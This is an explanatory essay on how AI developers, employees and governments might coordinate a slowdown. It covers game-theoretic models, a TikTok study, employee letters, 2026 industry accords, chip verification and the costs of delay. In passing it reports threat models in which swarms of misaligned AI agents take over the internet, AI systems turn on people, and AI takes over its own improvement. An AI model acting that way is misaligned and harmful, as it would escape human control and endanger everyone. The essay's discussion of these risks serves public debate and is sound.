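METR's estimate doesn't show which of these descriptions fits Anthropic better, because a doubling of speed could come from agents that replace researchers or from tools that make each researcher more productive. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. If automation continues, researchers who want to use their labour as leverage have a reason to do so soon, while their employers still need it. Their knowledge of the company's methods and risks may stay valuable for longer, since outsiders can see so little of the research.

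## When people would stop if others did

One researcher who stops work can slow her employer only a little, but several hundred who stop together could bring it to a halt. During 2026 many AI researchers, and the heads of some of their companies, said they wanted a way to slow the field down but that competition made it hard for anyone to slow down alone. The remedy depends on what each would do if the others did slow down.

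### Two games that differ in one payoff

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or continue. Higher numbers stand for outcomes a company likes better, and the first number in each pair is A's.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows, A gets 5 by continuing and 4 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by slowing. A therefore continues whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 4 by slowing. They are in a collective trap, an outcome that each participant's best individual choice helps to produce, though most would prefer a different one.

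Now suppose a company that continues alone gets 3 instead of 5, perhaps because its managers fear losing control of a system they built in a hurry.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it were sure the other would too. They may still race, because slowing alone remains the worst outcome. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p to A and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). A should therefore slow only if p is above two thirds.

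Credible information is enough to solve the assurance game. If B lets inspectors into its data centres and they confirm that it has slowed, A will slow too, and neither will want to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would learn from the same inspection only that it can now get 5 by continuing, so the companies also need a penalty. A fine of more than 2 for continuing makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine of 1.5 reduces the payoff from continuing alone to 3.5, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game, so a modest penalty may work if the companies can also see what their rivals are doing.

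Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other without a court. Suppose each round of the dilemma leads to another with probability d, and a single betrayal makes both companies continue in every later round. If both always slow, each can expect a total of 4/(1 − d). A company that betrays the other can expect 5 + 2d/(1 − d), so slowing is at least as good as betrayal if d is at least one third. But if a company expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest for good, it expects no later rounds, and the threat of punishment won't deter it.

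Trust is also harder to establish among many companies. Suppose the assurance game has ten companies, and any one that continues spoils the result for the rest. If each of A's nine rivals has an independent 95 per cent chance of slowing, the chance that all nine slow is 63 per cent, just short of the two thirds that A needs.

### Students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) looked for such a trap among American college students in 2023. They first asked each student who used TikTok or Instagram how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everybody else stayed. A computer would draw a random offer, and a student chosen for the study would receive it if it was above her stated price, so she had no reason to exaggerate. The researchers then asked for her price if they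 had also asked all the other participating students at her university to leave for money. Finally, they asked whether she would like all of these students, herself included, to leave together, and how much she would pay or need to be paid for that.

| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if the others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
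| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok, because the median Instagram user still wanted about $10 to leave even if others left too.

No joint departure took place. The researchers told students that it would go ahead if two thirds of their university signed up, but on average only about 7 per cent of students at these colleges belonged to the survey company's panel. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that this came close to deception. On average, Instagram users thought there was a 45 per cent chance it would happen, and those who thought it more likely were no less keen on it. The sample was also self-selected, since only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part.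 Among Instagram users who declined, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed.

The researchers also tested whether students' answers reflected a dislike of technology companies or other people's phone habits. They put the same questions to 272 users of map apps, who on average wanted a substantial payment before everyone gave up maps, which suggests that such dislike doesn't explain the TikTok result. It is harder to explain why only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, when 60 per cent would have paid for a month without it on campus. The experiment is therefore better evidence that students want to take a break together than that they want TikTok gone permanently.

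*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of four platforms, who valued them at between $78 and $101 a month. These users were putting a price on leaving while everyone else stayed, so the figures don't rule out that they would stop if others did.

The students' answers also suggest that roughly a fifth of TikTok users were in an assurance game, in which they would have left for nothing if others left too, but not alone. About 92 per cent wanted to be paid to leave alone, and about 72 per cent still wanted to be paid when the others were being asked to leave. Most users would therefore have preferred to stay even while others left. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that helping users to coordinate might not be enough to free them. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they particularly favour regulating features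 that make life worse for people without an account. Such rules would make someone who leaves alone better off.

### Promises with a trigger

A conditional commitment is a promise to act, or to stop, only if enough others do the same. An assurance contract formalises such promises by setting a trigger, say 500 signatures by a certain date. If 500 people sign, the promise binds them all, and if they don't, nobody owes anything. The fundraising site Kickstarter similarly charges backers only if a project reaches its target. In a threshold model, someone who waits for 500 others can never go first, but she can safely be the first to sign an assurance contract.

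An agreement's trigger, the level of participation it needs to take effect, matters a great deal. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and three decades later it is still not in force. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 countries that produced at least 55 per cent of emissions, and it took effect within a year, though it was also easier to join because each country set its own target. If ten AI developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of signing a contract, the contract would have a 35 per cent chance of taking effect if it required all ten signatures and a 93 per cent chance if it required eight. But the lower trigger might leave up to two developers free to race ahead.

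People may also leave signing to others if they expect the contract to succeed without them. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that the organiser pay signers a small bonus if the contract fails, so that signing is worthwhile even for people who expect it to fail. Fear of retaliation can keep people from signing, but an organiser can hide the names until the list is long enough.

A contract can still fail after its trigger is met if nobody enforces it. In an assurance game the signatories want to keep their word, but in a prisoner's dilemma each gains by breaking it once the others stop. Vague terms make the contract easier to break. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements,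 so it would have had a large say in whether a rival qualified.

### Employees acting together

In 2018 Google's employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Several thousand signed a letter demanding that Google withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and later that month it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

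The employees did not stop the work, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Their victory did not last either. In 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons.

OpenAI's staff succeeded faster and more completely. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following week more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

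The threat worked because nearly everyone made it and because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. An employee who left would still have had a job even if some colleagues had changed their minds. Staff also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion.

Joint action doesn't have to favour caution. OpenAI had given its non-profit board the power to put its mission before profit, but the staff defeated the board the first time it used that power against the chief executive. The directors had cited no particular danger from a model, so the staff were not simply choosing speed over safety. But Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, later wrote that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

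Employees of rival companies have also acted together. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let employees warn the public about risks. In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. They reasoned that the pressure could work only if people at each company did not know where the others stood, which is how cooperation fails in an assurance game. OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said contained similar limits.

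By 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more signed later. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that automating AI research might make progress impossible to control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

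In a statement, employees at the world's biggest AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, in case people needed them. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, inaccurately says that they urged the government to slow AI development itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

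The signatories showed one another how many of them were worried, but they didn't promise to stop working or name an event that would make them stop. OpenAI's staff had made a specific threat with a clear condition in 2023. A similar threat over safety would be riskier, because a rival laboratory may not want to hire people who have just refused to do its kind of work. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed disputed their dismissal in an open letter and warned that it might have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, an employee who fears for her job has more reason to wait for others to sign first.

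### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that much of the American public would accept slower progress. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported later that year that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe. AI researchers were more divided. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, about 35 per cent preferred slower progress over the next five years, 27 per cent the current pace and 38 per cent something faster, though their views may have changed since.

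A September 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research found that 64 per cent of about 2,300 respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, notes that a technology think tank has accused the Democratic-aligned firm of asking leading questions. The poll also asked about danger and job losses, but someone can fear AI and still want their own country to build it first.

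None of these surveys shows which game people are in. To find out, a pollster would have to ask developers whether they would slow down if every rival did, and whether they would still slow down if one rival didn't.

### Which game AI developers are in

Amodei came close to answering both questions in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The first step was the only one Anthropic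 committed to taking without waiting for others.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The heads of other large AI companies soon joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

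On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

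These statements suggest an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make them too, since it gains if its rivals slow down. OpenAI's leaders had made a similar proposal in May 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence*. They said people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI, and suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. No such agreement followed, and OpenAI kept releasing stronger models.

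Whether a company prefers a joint slowdown to continuing alone depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Suppose a company that continues alone wins the whole market, worth 1, unless it causes a disaster. In a disaster, which has probability q, it wins nothing and suffers a loss of L. If both companies slow down, they share the market safely and get 0.5 each. Continuing alone is worth (1 − q) − qL, so a company prefers the joint slowdown if q is above 0.5/(1 + L). If its managers think a disaster would only lose them the market, L is zero and they will join only if the risk exceeds 50 per cent. If they think a disaster would be four times as bad as winning is good, L is 4 and they will join if the risk exceeds 10 per cent.

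Two companies can therefore face the same facts and be in different games. A cautious developer that would gladly stop if the others did will still continue if it expects one confident rival to continue. This is probably the best description of the industry, where leaders differ widely on the risk and all of them gain by sounding cooperative. An agreement should therefore include penalties, even if most signatories would keep their word without them.

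OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that President Trump described it as "morally binding". The accord may build trust among companies that already want to be careful, but it gives a company that wants to race no reason to stop.

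### Measuring and checking a limit

Any limit needs a measure that rivals accept. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of text before seeing it, and N is the number of pieces, perplexity is e^(−(1/N)Σ ln p_i). A model that gives each piece a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

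Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers would also turn to more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of text. Even honest comparisons can mislead if the models split text into different pieces. If one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1 in 100, its perplexity on that word is 100. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, although both models gave the whole word the same probability.

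Inspectors could instead count chips, as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than 10 billion dollars, and equipping each new data centre would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to its cost.

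A secret project would then have at most a hundredth of the world's computing power. But if better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, then after about four and a half years that hundredth could do what the whole stock could do at the start. Slowing AI research would slow the improvement in methods, which is one reason to limit research as well as chips. Kokotajlo's plan would make companies publish their research, which would help inspectors notice dangerous work but might also help a secret project.

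### Antitrust law and newcomers

Competitors that agree to hold back products may break American antitrust law, which forbids agreements to restrain trade. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt.

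Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Companies may lawfully lobby together for a rule, and if Congress imposes it on all of them, they need no private agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a broader power to pace the frontier. Such a law would provide the penalties that a voluntary accord lacks.

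A law could also cover newcomers. If today's leaders stopped under a private agreement, investors might move their money to a company that had not signed, and some of the leaders' researchers might follow. A rule for anyone who trains a model above a certain capability avoids this, though it could protect the leaders from competition if only they can afford to comply. Kokotajlo would let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier, because he fears a few people controlling all the most capable systems. That would spread power more widely, but more companies would then have to keep the agreement.

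### A slowdown between the United States and China

No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so it has to rely on inspection and on each side's ability to respond to a violation. Kokotajlo's plan tries to reduce the reward for leaving. If the countries kept building data centres during a slowdown, whoever broke the agreement could race ahead with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. He would have both countries destroy the new data centres if the agreement collapsed. This would return them roughly to where they began, but each would have to trust that the other had destroyed its share.

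Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, and the economy roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown.

Amodei wants American rules and export controls on chips while the government seeks an agreement with China, and he considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so rules in one country cannot provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

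A pause would be more convincing than a speech, because a country that only wanted its rival to slow down would be reluctant to give up some of its own progress. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a three-month American pause would use up less than half of the lead. It might use up even less if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress largely follows American progress. But the Chinese government could see the pause as an opportunity to catch up. So far the two governments have taken the much smaller step of setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

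### What a delay would cost

Slowing down would also postpone whatever good advanced AI can do. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 31 million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all 8.2 billion people alive by about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by almost 4 points.

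These figures probably exaggerate the harm of a delay, because people would still have today's AI. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, it would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. On the other hand, a delay saves nobody if researchers don't use it to make AI safer, or if a less careful developer takes the lead in the meantime.

Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and puts the chance of a total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent. If he is right, a ten-year delay is a small sacrifice. Franzen, a technology journalist, expects an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value humanity's survival, and worries more about people who misuse AI. He thinks a long delay could lead to more deaths than it prevented, although he too wants companies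 and governments to cooperate on safety.
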